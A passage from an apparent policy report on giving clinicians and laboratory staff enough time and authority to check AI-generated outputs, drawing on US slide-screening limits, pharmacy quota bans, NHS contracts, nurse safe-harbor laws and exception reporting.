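|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 24 | 24 | 26 | 32 |
| Consultations and other notes | 360 | 264 | 286 | 352 |
| Output checks | 0 | 60 | 65 | 80 |
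| Audit | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 360 | 330 | 357 | 438 |
| Left over from six hours | 0 | 30 | 3 | −78 |

The scribe makes room for two more patients, but the manager has booked eight. The GP now has eight minutes for 86 minutes of checks and audit. If she does the audit, she has two minutes left to check 32 drafts, or less than four seconds each. To finish both the checks and the audit, she would have to stay 78 minutes late.

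The GP saves no time if a proper check takes three and three-quarter minutes. If it takes five, she loses half an hour a day compared with typing. She also saves no time if the scribe saves less than two and three-quarter minutes of typing. The five-system study of AI scribes found a saving of about a minute per patient after editing in the record. At that rate, the GP would gain 18 minutes a day after doing her share of the audit, enough for one more patient.

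If twenty of the GP's drafts take a minute each to check and the other four take ten, the average is two and a half minutes, but a manager who times only a few ordinary drafts will plan for one minute each. Even the correct average would allow too little time on some days, so the GP's schedule also needs some slack. On a day with eight difficult drafts, the checks would take 96 minutes instead of 60.

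### Limits on slide screening in American laboratories

For decades, the law has limited how fast people may check cervical screening slides. Screeners, or cytotechnologists, examine cervical cells under a microscope for cancer or changes that could lead to it. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the American limit to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Pap mills", laboratories that processed Pap tests cheaply and rewarded screeners for rushing. Some paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

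Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. Under the resulting rules, one person may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on them, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit is proportionally lower for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener, reassess it every six months, and not treat the maximum as a performance target.

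Computer assistance complicated the count. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which picks out 22 areas of each slide. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as negative. If she does, she has to examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed 200 slides a day with this system and later 170 with a rival's, but laboratories and inspectors counted the slides differently. In 2010 the regulators settled on a formula, which the CDC (2012), the American public health agency, set out in a presentation:

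1.5 × (slides examined both ways) + 0.5 × (selected areas only) + 1 × (whole slide only) ≤ 100

A screener who looks only at the selected areas can therefore still reach 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The evidence for that pace was poor. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) reports that the highest average in the trial behind the approval, 230 slides a day, came from a person who screened for only four and a half hours. That person had examined about 130 slides a day, and the researchers had scaled the figure up to eight hours. Nobody had tested how tired someone would be after 230 slides.

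Elsheikh and colleagues then tested the effect of faster screening. Three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, they tried to meet a target about 15% above that pace. The screeners' colleagues rescreened all 9,667 slides.

| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
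| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Measured false-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The fall in abnormal findings was unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in false negatives could have been, although the colleagues who rescreened the slides probably missed errors too. When the screeners reported a borderline abnormality at the faster pace, the woman was more likely to have the virus that causes most cervical cancer, which suggests they had begun to miss less obvious cases. Their accuracy fell even though their average pace was legal. By the 2010 formula, they averaged about 83 slides on fast days, almost exactly what the rules allow for the 6.7 hours they spent screening.

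The researchers had told the screeners that the expectation was not a quota, but the screeners treated it as one, and two used a timer to keep up. The screeners stopped discussing difficult slides with colleagues, thought less about the patients, and felt guilty about it. They also ran out of slides before the end of their shift, so they could have slowed down. The sample was only three people in one laboratory, but the result suggests that time reserved for checks may go unused if an employer still measures staff by output.

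Elsheikh (2015) reports that a second small study, with the rival system, had similar results. Most errors in the studies he reviewed were changes that the computer had shown the screener but she had not recognised. He argues that the federal limit is too high. By his summary, the American Society of Cytopathology recommends that a laboratory's average with computer assistance should not exceed 70 slides a day by the official count, that nobody should screen for more than seven hours, and that screeners should examine at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. A laboratory that stayed within the legal limit by skipping the slower full examinations would break the last rule.

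Some states set lower limits. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, proposed standards in August 2026 that would allow eighty cervical slides in a workday of at least eight hours. California's limit is also eighty.

Laboratories have not always kept to the federal limit. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch anyone screening too many slides. When he found a breach with his calculator, the staff were completely surprised. They had checked that nobody exceeded 100 slides a day but had not compared the total with the hours worked. He estimated that laboratories had set at least 95% of screeners' personal limits at the legal maximum, so the six-monthly reviews had apparently changed little.

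Inspectors still find such problems. A federal *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) from March cited a laboratory for lacking proper procedures to set, reassess and document personal limits. An inspection report from June, also titled *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), found that a laboratory had no proper procedures to reduce limits for short days or to record slides and hours. The usual penalty for exceeding a limit is well designed, because the laboratory has to rescreen every slide from that day, which takes back the time it gained by hurrying and gives patients a second reading.

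Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired the college's cytopathology committee, considers the limits one of the main reasons quality has improved since 1988, though she says the numbers had no scientific basis. Both can be true, because almost any limit would have stopped quotas of 200 slides read entirely by hand. But laboratories also introduced better ways of preparing slides and more retrospective reviews in those years, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the limits.

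Manufacturers now sell AI under the same counting rules. In its manual for the older ThinPrep system, Hologic (2021) warns that the daily maximum is an upper limit and should never be treated as an expectation. The instructions for its newer AI system, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), likewise advise supervisors to set individual limits. But a laboratory manager is likely to see the product page, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, before the manual. That page advertises that the half-slide count "increases workload potential" and cites studies in which each case took about half as long to review.

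### Pharmacy quotas in California

California tried to remove the pressure to hurry without setting a maximum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 362* (2021) bans quotas at chain pharmacies. According to the law firm ECJ's article *SB 362 Prohibits Use of Quotas at Chain Pharmacies*, the ban covers chains with at least 75 shops in the state. *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* defines a quota as a fixed number or formula that a chain uses to measure staff on work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's licence. Chains also may not tell staff that such a quota exists.

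One reason legislators gave for the quota ban was that the state pharmacy board could not determine whether to discipline a pharmacist who broke the rules or penalise a pharmacy whose working conditions "leave little choice but noncompliance", according to Quarles' *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California*. The same reasoning applies to doctors. The ban gives the board a rule to enforce against the employer, but the GMC has no such rule to enforce when a British hospital sets an unsafe list.

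Even without a quota, a chain can rush a pharmacist by leaving her alone to fill 400 prescriptions a day while customers wait. California soon passed another law, which suggests that legislators did not think banning quotas was enough. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *California Expands No Pharmacist Left Alone Pharmacy Staffing Requirements* explains that under Assembly Bill 1286 the pharmacist in charge may make staffing decisions, a chain must always provide at least one clerk or technician dedicated to pharmacy work, and community pharmacies must report medication errors. The error reports may eventually show whether pharmacies are safer when pharmacists are less rushed, although a pharmacist with more time may also report more of her mistakes.

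A similar ban would help Bell if her hospital ranked radiologists by scans per hour, but it would not shorten her list.

### Reserved hours in NHS job plans

NHS consultants, the senior doctors in British hospitals, already have contracts that reserve time for work other than seeing patients. A full-time consultant in England normally works ten four-hour blocks a week. Under the standard contract, about seven and a half of these are for direct clinical care and two and a half for supporting activities such as training, teaching and clinical audit. The consultant and a manager agree the split each year in a job plan, and the consultant can appeal if they can't reach agreement.

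System audits fit easily into the supporting time. Two hours a month is about half an hour a week, or 5% of the ten hours of weekly supporting time. At six minutes per note, five doctors can compare 100 AI-drafted notes with the recordings each month. Output checks belong in direct clinical care, which already includes paperwork about individual patients. If a hospital counted them as supporting activities, reports would go unchecked until the doctor's next session for training or other supporting work.

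The contract has not fully protected this time. Many hospitals have advertised consultant posts with only one or one and a half supporting blocks. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges has treated about one and a half as the minimum a doctor needs just to stay up to date and keep her licence to practise. In such a post, AI audits would compete for time with the reading and courses that help her recognise AI errors. A written allocation still lets her show how much time the hospital has taken away. Nurses and social workers seldom have an equivalent, so their employers would have to write the time into rotas or caseload policies.

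### How an employer could set the time

The employer first has to measure how long an adequate check takes. It can plant known errors in a set of old cases, give staff different amounts of time to check them, and record how many errors they catch. If staff catch half the errors in one minute, 80% in two and a half and 83% in five, the last two and a half minutes add little. The employer then has to decide how many missed errors it will accept. Moriarty similarly argues that a laboratory that wants to catch 95% of abnormalities, and can do so only at forty slides a day, should set its limit at forty. She admits this would be far below the usual American pace.

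A minimum time per case is easy to understand, but it wastes time on simple cases and may be too short for hard ones. A cap on the daily caseload lets the professional decide how to divide her time, but it works badly if cases become harder and the cap stays the same. The slide rules partly address this by giving more weight to slides that need a full examination. A hospital could do the same with scans, for instance by counting a chest CT as several X-rays. Whoever sets the weights needs current evidence on how long each type of case takes, because if the weights are too low, the cap will allow more work than the professional has time to check.

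Checking every output equally may also be a poor use of limited time. An employer could require a full check wherever an error could do serious harm and sample the rest. The GP might check every dose, allergy, diagnosis and promised follow-up in full, and leave routine wording to the monthly audit. The choice has to depend on what an error would do to the patient. If the tool selects which outputs get a full check, those in which it is confidently wrong will be missed.

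The sample also has to reveal the errors that people miss. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how most American laboratories estimate their accuracy by rechecking slides they have reported as negative. The recheck found only 30% of the mildest missed abnormalities and none of the more serious ones, because the second screener often missed the same things as the first. Laboratories therefore commonly reported finding well over 95% of abnormalities, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Some British and Canadian laboratories instead had a colleague look quickly at slides before the main screening. The abnormal slides found in the main screening then showed how many the quick look had missed. An AI audit can also measure how many errors people miss by including cases whose errors the auditors already know.

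The checks also need funding, which can come from the tool's saving if the business case uses the net saving and sets aside the audit hours before the hospital cuts any budget. UW Health, for example, would have to restore part of the $2 million it cut from its budget if checks took longer than planned. If checks cost more than the tool saves but still make patients safer, the money has to come from elsewhere, as it does for other safety measures.

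Finally, the employer needs a rule for what happens when staff lose their checking time. It could agree in advance to stop using a tool, or to shorten the list, if staff have had less than the agreed time for two weeks. The viewing or record software can often log how long each case was open, so nobody has to add up the hours by hand. If the employer switched the tool off, it would lose the saving as well as the checks, which gives managers a reason to protect both. Switching off works for an AI scribe, because the GP can go back to typing if her slots go back to fifteen minutes. It would not help Bell unless the hospital also shortened her list, since she cannot read a scan in thirty seconds with or without the tool.

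### Whether existing rules mention time

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit duties to support the people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". Neither article mentions time. A regulator could reasonably decide that a person without time to check lacks the necessary support, but a hospital could argue that it met the duty by providing a course and a help desk.

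The articles could also protect time for checks through a system's instructions for use. The Act requires developers to describe oversight measures in these instructions and users to follow the instructions. If a developer wrote that a radiologist needs nine minutes per scan, a hospital that allowed thirty seconds would be breaking the rule. American laboratories already have to follow workload limits that the FDA made manufacturers include in their instructions. But a developer that advertises speed is unlikely to volunteer a minimum time.

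An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. These duties do not bind hospitals in Britain.

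According to Mondaq's summary, the National Commission asks the UK's health departments for guidance on how an organisation should prepare for AI (recommendation 30) and asks healthcare providers to ensure that staff are well equipped to use it (recommendation 33). HTN reports that a readiness toolbox would help providers assess whether they can deploy a product and deliver the necessary risk controls. Neither summary mentions time for checks, but the toolbox would be a good place to include it. Before declaring itself ready, a hospital could have to state how many minutes it has allowed for each output check.

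Officials have talked more about the time AI will free than about the time needed to check its output. The MHRA's announcement of the recommendations mentions clinicians' time only as something AI could release for patients. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, came closest to raising the need for checking time when she said that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity to implement and monitor AI at the scale needed. Her charity did research for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Young people in the Commission's focus groups had also worried about "shortcuts" in a pressured system, according to its research report.

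Professional bodies have concentrated on training. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the Royal College of Radiologists promises to support doctors' training in AI. Its president, Stephen Harden, was particularly pleased that the Commission backed monitoring of AI tools in use, but he did not say in the MHRA announcement when radiologists would do that work. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, has gone further on workload in general by advising GPs to limit themselves to 25 patient contacts a day. In the invented clinic, that advice would have ruled out seeing 32 patients in a day. It is only advice, though, and a limit on patients does not reserve any time for checking.

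England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines safety problems across the NHS, may provide more evidence about hospitals. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB announced an investigation of ambient voice technology, another name for AI scribes, and welcomed guidance for manufacturers on how people actually use their products. Its investigators could time the checks on ordinary shifts, which would give hospitals a better starting figure than a supplier's estimate.

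### Would the time be well spent?

In some departments, checks would use up the time the employer bought the tool to save. If the GP needs five minutes to check each draft, the scribe has never saved her time, and a schedule that assumes it does works only because she skips the checks. A tool that saves no time may still be worth having if it lets the GP look at her patients while they talk, or helps a radiologist find more tumours. The employer would then be paying for better care and should not expect more appointments as well.

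Staff can also wait out a minimum time without checking anything. If the record system locks the "approve" button for two minutes, a tired doctor can answer email until it unlocks. Staff may also treat the minimum as the correct amount, much as Moriarty saw a danger that laboratories would treat the slide limit as a quota. Planted errors help show whether people are using the time to check. If employers punish staff for missing these errors, staff will learn to hunt for the planted ones, so employers should use the results mainly to adjust the time, the training and the tool.

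Time alone does not eliminate automation bias. Doctors in the trial in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. How doctors use the time also matters. If a hospital wants its radiologists to read the images before they turn on the tool's marks, it has to assign them fewer cases because this method is slower. When the screeners in Elsheikh's experiment were trying to go faster, they dropped their own extra safeguards, such as a quick look outside the areas the computer had selected.

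Better tools may need less checking. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists* reports that an AI system classed nearly 70% of cervical slides as negative. Cytologists agreed on 98.27% of those 29,625 slides and found only borderline or mild changes on the other 510 or so. If these results held in ordinary use, a laboratory could reasonably stop examining every negative slide and spend the time on the others. But a cancer missed by both the AI and the cytologist would have counted as agreement, so the laboratory would need an independent measure, such as a later biopsy, before relying on the 98.27% figure.

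The same standard could apply to other tools. An employer that wants to shorten a check should repeat the planted-error test on the current version of the tool, then use the AI's error rate and the share of errors that staff catch to estimate how many mistakes will get past them. If no more get through than before, the employer can shorten the check and count the minutes as time saved. It should test again after each major update, because the GP's four minutes of typing and two and a half minutes of checking apply only to the version she was using when somebody timed her.

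## The power to override, slow down and report

Suppose the GP gets her two and a half minutes to check each AI-drafted note. One morning she finds several serious errors, corrects them and finishes twenty minutes late. If her manager brings up the delay at her annual review, she will probably check faster next time, even though her schedule includes time for checking.

Professionals need three powers to use checking time properly. They must be able to override a single output, so that the current patient gets the right decision. They must be able to slow or stop work that they cannot check at the required pace. They must also be able to report a tool or a target as unsafe, because otherwise the next shift starts with the same problem. An employer can grant one of these powers and withhold another. Dr Bell could reject any mark on any scan, and she reported her list twice, but she could not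 shorten it.

### Overriding an AI output

The GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* draws on interviews with seventeen doctors who use AI, held between August and October 2024. Many felt confident about overriding an AI system if necessary and thought they remained responsible for the patient, according to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. Some doubted that the tools saved time, because they did not trust certain diagnostic systems and spent longer checking the results.

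The interviews record what doctors believe about themselves, not how often they overrule a tool or what happens when they do. All seventeen had recently used AI and had already answered a survey about it, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most doctors. Some did not know whether software they used at work counted as AI.

Nurses often have less freedom to disagree. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the experience of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada with fourteen years at his hospital. An AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the nurse in charge told Hart to give her intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to do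 it anyway, and he refused. A doctor happened to overhear the argument and ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

Some employers require staff to get permission before questioning an AI tool's results. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California needed a doctor's approval to question the results of a widely used sepsis program. A 2021 study had found that the program performed substantially worse than its developer, Epic, reported. Epic says it has since released a better version.

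National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that 17% of this group (about 43 nurses) could override the program, 31% (about 78) could not, and 34% (about 85) needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union's members have protested against hospital AI, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the figures are poor evidence of how common such rules are, but they do show that the rules exist at more than one hospital.

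Requiring a nurse to get a doctor's permission before overriding the program is sometimes justified. A patient can die if the nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert, and the doctor may know something the nurse does not. The rule becomes dangerous when no doctor is free to answer, or when the nurse has to carry out the program's recommendation while she waits.

An employer can also discourage overrides by making them slow. Suppose an alert sounds ten times in a shift and half of the alerts are false, as Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated for his own hospital. Accepting an alert takes one click, while rejecting it takes a three-minute note and a five-minute wait for a doctor. A nurse who rejects all five false alerts spends 40 minutes doing so. Accepting them takes her only five clicks, but her colleagues then carry out unnecessary tests. The hospital could remove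 most of this difference in time by asking for the same one-line reason whether she agrees or disagrees.

An organization should not set a minimum or maximum rate of overrides. A nurse who rarely overrides a tool may be using a good one, or may have stopped checking its outputs. The system audit can determine which, if it covers outputs that staff accepted as well as those they rejected.

### How a Texas nurse objects to an assignment

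Several American states have "safe harbor" laws for nurses, and American Nurse (2026) describes the Texas version as the most established. The Texas law shows how a professional can object to unsafe work without losing her licence or job, although it was not written with AI in mind.

Suppose a nurse in a Texas hospital has to take over twelve patients using AI-drafted summaries that she has no time to check against the records. Under the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020), she must invoke safe harbor before she starts, or later in the shift if the assignment changes enough to put patients at risk. She gives her supervisor a short written request with her name, the time and place, who gave her the assignment, and why she objects. If a patient needs her immediately, she can object aloud, and the supervisor must write down her objection. The Texas Occupations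 Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* requires both of them to sign that record. She completes a longer account before she goes home.

The supervisor may solve the problem immediately by finding another nurse. If not, the nurse can usually do the work while a nursing peer review committee considers whether the assignment violated her duty to her patients. The board cannot discipline her for doing the work in the meantime, and her employer cannot punish her for requesting the review. She cannot sign these rights away in a contract. The law also covers administrative decisions that directly affect her ability to do her duty, so she can object to a staffing plan as well as to an order about one patient. If she questions whether a doctor's order is medically reasonable, however, the medical staff or medical director decides.

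Safe harbor would not let her sign a statement that she had checked the summaries when she had not. It does not cover unprofessional or criminal conduct, and the board gives falsification as an example. It also does not let her take on work she lacks the basic skills to do. It protects her licence and her job, but the statute does not bar an injured patient from suing for negligence.

Refusing the work altogether is riskier for the nurse. Her employer must consider the committee's finding before disciplining her for the refusal, but is not bound by it if a nurse administrator believes in good faith that the committee got her duty wrong. A separate provision, *Tex. Occ. Code § 301.352*, lets a nurse refuse an act that would break the board's rules or be grounds for reporting her, if she gives that reason at the time.

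The Texas Occupations Code's *Retaliatory Action* lets a nurse who suffers retaliation sue for her losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, and for her job back or three months' severance pay. It also lets a licensing agency impose a penalty of up to $25,000. If the employer punished the nurse within 60 days of a good-faith request, the court presumes the request was the reason unless the employer rebuts this.

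### Whether nurses use it

New Mexico has a similar law. *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later* collected answers from 463 people, nearly all of them nurses, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only 52% had heard of the law, and 25% said their employer had explained it. About one in five said that they or a colleague had been in a situation that justified invoking the law, but only 8% said that either had invoked it.

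Of the 37 people (8% of 463) who knew of a case, 6%, or about two people, reported retaliation, 31% reported none, and 63% did not know. The written comments are more troubling. One nurse said that a supervisor had laughed at the attempt, others feared for their jobs, and another complained that the paperwork was ridiculous and that "the law protects administration not the patients". Four in five of those who answered the question said that no review had taken place afterwards. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey can't show how common these experiences are, but it does show ways a legal right can fail on a ward.

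One complaint was that some nurses had to invoke safe harbor before the previous shift had told them about their patients, when they did not yet know whether the assignment was unsafe. The same difficulty decided part of an earlier Texas case.

In May 2007, seven nurses were due to work the night shift in a Dallas-area intensive care unit with fourteen patients. One patient needed a dedicated nurse, so one of the other nurses would have to take three. It was Sandra Taylor's turn, and she called the assignment unsafe. By her account, the nurse in charge told her that she would have to take all three patients even if she invoked safe harbor, so she didn't. She and two colleagues went home, and the hospital fired them. In *Taylor et al v. Lone Star HMA LP* (2009), Judge Barbara Lynn of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas let Taylor and one colleague take their retaliation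 claims towards trial, because each knew something worrying about a patient assigned to her. Lynn rejected the claim of the third nurse, who knew nothing about her patients and argued that three were always too many. The judge thought that argument would give every nurse "an effective veto power over any assignment".

### Why employers want limits on refusal

Employers object that when one person refuses work, someone else has to do it or a patient goes without care. After the three nurses left, four remained for fourteen patients. Unless the hospital found replacements, three of them would have had to share thirteen patients. Taylor may have been right about her own assignment, but walking out could have made the other nurses' assignments worse.

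Physicians Practice (2026), which advises people who run medical practices, says that a manager who ignores a genuine objection may let a patient come to harm, while one who acts on every objection wastes staff time and may reward people who object insincerely. It suggests leaning towards caution because the first mistake is more serious.

A few limits would answer most of the employers' objection. The professional should have to give facts about the work, not just say that she feels overloaded. In intensive care, those facts may depend on how ill each patient is, but a radiologist with sixty CT scans to read in half an hour need only cite the length of the list. She should continue with whatever she can do safely and hand over the rest to a named person. Her supervisor should have to answer within minutes, by finding help, shortening the list or instructing her in writing to continue. Colleagues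 can review the case later, and she should lose her protection only if she had no reasonable basis for objecting. Texas courts judge good faith partly by the employee's training and experience, and the Fifth Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, applied that standard to dismissed nurses. A newly qualified nurse can therefore be protected despite a mistake that would not be excused in a senior nurse.

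If Bell reads three scans properly under these limits, fifty-seven remain unread. The manager, who has more ways to help than she does, then has to decide whether those scans wait, go to another hospital or get a quick look with a warning attached.

### Exception reports by NHS doctors

Resident doctors in England, who are still in training, have a different protection. When their work differs from their agreed schedule, for example because they stay late or miss a break, they can file an exception report and claim pay or time off. Until recently, a senior doctor had to approve the report. Dr D'Sa, a resident doctor who campaigned for the change, told The Doctor that there had been "so many barriers" to reporting.

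Since 4 February 2026, reports of extra hours have gone to the human resources department instead. The BMA's *Exception reporting in England* (2026), a guide from the doctors' trade union, explains that when a doctor reports up to two extra hours, the employer may check only whether she worked them, not whether she needed to. She has 28 days to report. A trust pays £500 each time it discloses a report improperly, and the fine for failing to give a doctor access to the reporting system rose from £250 to £500 in August.

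A resident who stayed 78 minutes late to check AI drafts, as the GP with thirty-two patients would have to, could therefore claim for all 78 minutes without justifying her decision to a supervisor. That removes one penalty for checking but does not make the shift safer while she is working it. A doctor who signs the drafts unread and leaves on time has no extra hours to report. The scheme does not cover consultants such as Bell.

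Exception reports could also reveal how much time doctors spend checking AI output. NHS Employers' *Exception reporting data collection* (2026) says that NHS England now collects standardised figures from trusts every quarter. But HR needs to confirm only the hours, so the figures may show that doctors are staying late and not why. A tick box for "checking AI output" would make the figures much more useful.

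The reformed rules forbid retaliation and require trusts to survey doctors about it. NHS Employers' *Protections against experiencing detriment due to exception reporting* (2025) gives examples, such as a consultant who warns residents that anyone who reports may get poor feedback in their annual training assessment. It is too early to know whether the new rules have made such threats rarer. NHS Employers' *Exception reporting reform FAQs* predicts that reports will rise at first, so a trust with more reports after February 2026 has not necessarily become a worse place to work.

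### Reporting a tool or a target

British doctors have a professional duty to raise concerns about risks to patients, but many don't. The British Sociological Association's *One in five resident doctors keep silent when witnessing unsafe clinical practices* reports research presented in September 2026. The researcher, Dr Wang, said that resident doctors often fail to report because they fear for their careers or don't believe that anyone will act. Legal protection helps only with the fear, so a doctor whose earlier reports of errors by an AI scribe went unanswered still has little reason to report another.

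The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects British workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including risks to patients. A doctor can use it against an employer that punishes her for warning that a tool or a schedule is unsafe. She can also speak in confidence to the Freedom to Speak Up guardian at her NHS trust, as every trust has one, and she can go to NHS England or the GMC if her own organisation does not respond. The Act does not oblige the employer to fix the problem, and a doctor may win her case long after the danger has reached other patients.

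Who should receive a report depends on the problem. The developer can repair a tool that often invents drug doses, and a regulator can warn other hospitals that use it. The MHRA has urged GP practices to report harm and inaccuracies from clinical AI tools to its Yellow Card scheme, according to Pulse. The scheme may therefore receive reports about AI scribes that the MHRA does not regulate as medical devices. But a Yellow Card report will not shorten a clinician's patient list. Complaints about targets usually go up through the management that set them, so staff also need someone outside that chain to complain to.

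Incident reports also miss most errors that staff correct in time. A GP who removes an invented allergy from an AI scribe's draft note has prevented the harm and has no injured patient to report. If she could flag the correction with one click, the hospital would learn how often the scribe invents things, and she would not have to choose between reporting and seeing her next patient.

### Rights in union contracts and laws

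Union contracts can give staff a say before their employer brings in a tool. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a sensor that patients wear on the chest, in a cancer unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, had used a contractual right to demand a formal discussion with managers beforehand. She told Scientific American that nurses asked how quickly they would have to respond to alerts and got few clear answers. The hospital tried the device anyway and dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

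The contract gave the nurses a meeting but no power to delay the pilot. A stronger clause would require the employer to state in advance how many alerts it expects, how long staff will have for each, and who may ignore one. It would also bar discipline for an override that the nurse had reasonable grounds to make. These terms would protect only staff covered by the contract, but a law can protect more people. California's law on clinicians' independent judgement will apply whether or not a health facility's staff have a union. Nurses would still need to know during a night shift that they could rely on the law, and the New Mexico survey suggests that many would not know this.

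### A junior doctor and a full waiting room

Dr Dunn qualified four months ago and is working an evening shift in an emergency department with thirty people waiting. An AI tool rates a man with stomach pain as low risk and drafts his discharge letter. She has examined him, thinks he is in too much pain for that rating, and wants him to have a scan. Hospital policy lets her override the tool if a senior doctor agrees, but the senior doctor is treating a cardiac arrest.

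Dunn can discharge the man in one click, but to keep him she has to interrupt somebody senior, defend a hunch against a computer and use a bed that the department needs. Her power to override therefore depends on a conversation that many doctors at her stage find hard to start. The RCP (2025), the professional body for hospital physicians, reports that over a fifth of respondents to the GMC's 2025 survey of doctors in training felt hesitant about escalating patient care.

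The policy would work better if she needed permission to send the man home but could keep him without it until a senior doctor had considered the disagreement. That default suits discharge decisions, but it would not have settled Hart's case, where both delaying treatment and giving the patient fluids were dangerous. In cases like that, staff need a doctor they can reach at once.

Dunn also has twelve AI-drafted letters to approve, with about a minute for each. She is unlikely to announce that she is stopping work, but she might manage to ask the consultant, "Should I check these letters or see the next patient?" The consultant can then call in help or delay the letters until tomorrow. Better still, the software could alert the consultant whenever the queue of unchecked letters gets too long, so that nobody has to rely on the most junior person in the room to speak up.

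After the shift, Dunn can claim her extra hours and report the tool's rating. HR may keep her name confidential, but if she was the only resident on duty, anyone with the rota can guess who complained. She would be safer if the department reviewed a few disagreements with the tool every week, because then her case would be one of several.

### What a useful record contains

A record of a check should show what the professional checked, what she compared it with, and what she didn't check. For an AI-drafted note, it could be one line: "Doses, allergies and follow-up checked against my own notes; routine wording not checked." The software can add the time, the tool's version and how long the draft was open, so she doesn't have to type them. If she overrides an output, she should add the fact that persuaded her, such as a patient's dialysis catheter.

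The Texas form is a good starting point for an objection because it names the person who gave the assignment. An objection about AI should also state how many outputs the professional had to check, how many minutes she had, what she proposed instead and what her supervisor replied. Bell's emails to her manager would be much stronger evidence if they included "sixty CT scans, thirty minutes" rather than a general complaint about workload.

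Some records protect only the employer. If Dunn cannot send a letter without ticking "I have reviewed this draft", the hospital will have twelve signed statements that she checked the letters and no record that she had only a minute for each. She should also have the option to tick "not fully checked", and the system should record how many cases were waiting. A log of overrides is also one-sided if managers use it to find nurses who disagree with the tool but never count how often those nurses were right.

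Woodworth (2024), in *Causal Connection for Protected Conduct Not Proven in Retaliation Claim*, advises employers that a "paper trail" of earlier policy violations can defeat a claim of retaliation. The advice draws on the case of a Texas nurse who said that her hospital had fired her for reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. The hospital, which had already warned her twice about her conduct, said that it had fired her for a third violation, disclosing the child's health information. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in the hospital's favour in December 2023, as TCJL's *SCOTX Reverses El Paso Court of Appeals in Wrongful Termination Case* reports. Hospitals need such files to deal with staff who do behave badly, but a professional who raises concerns needs her own dated record of what she said and how her manager answered. She should leave out anything that identifies a patient.
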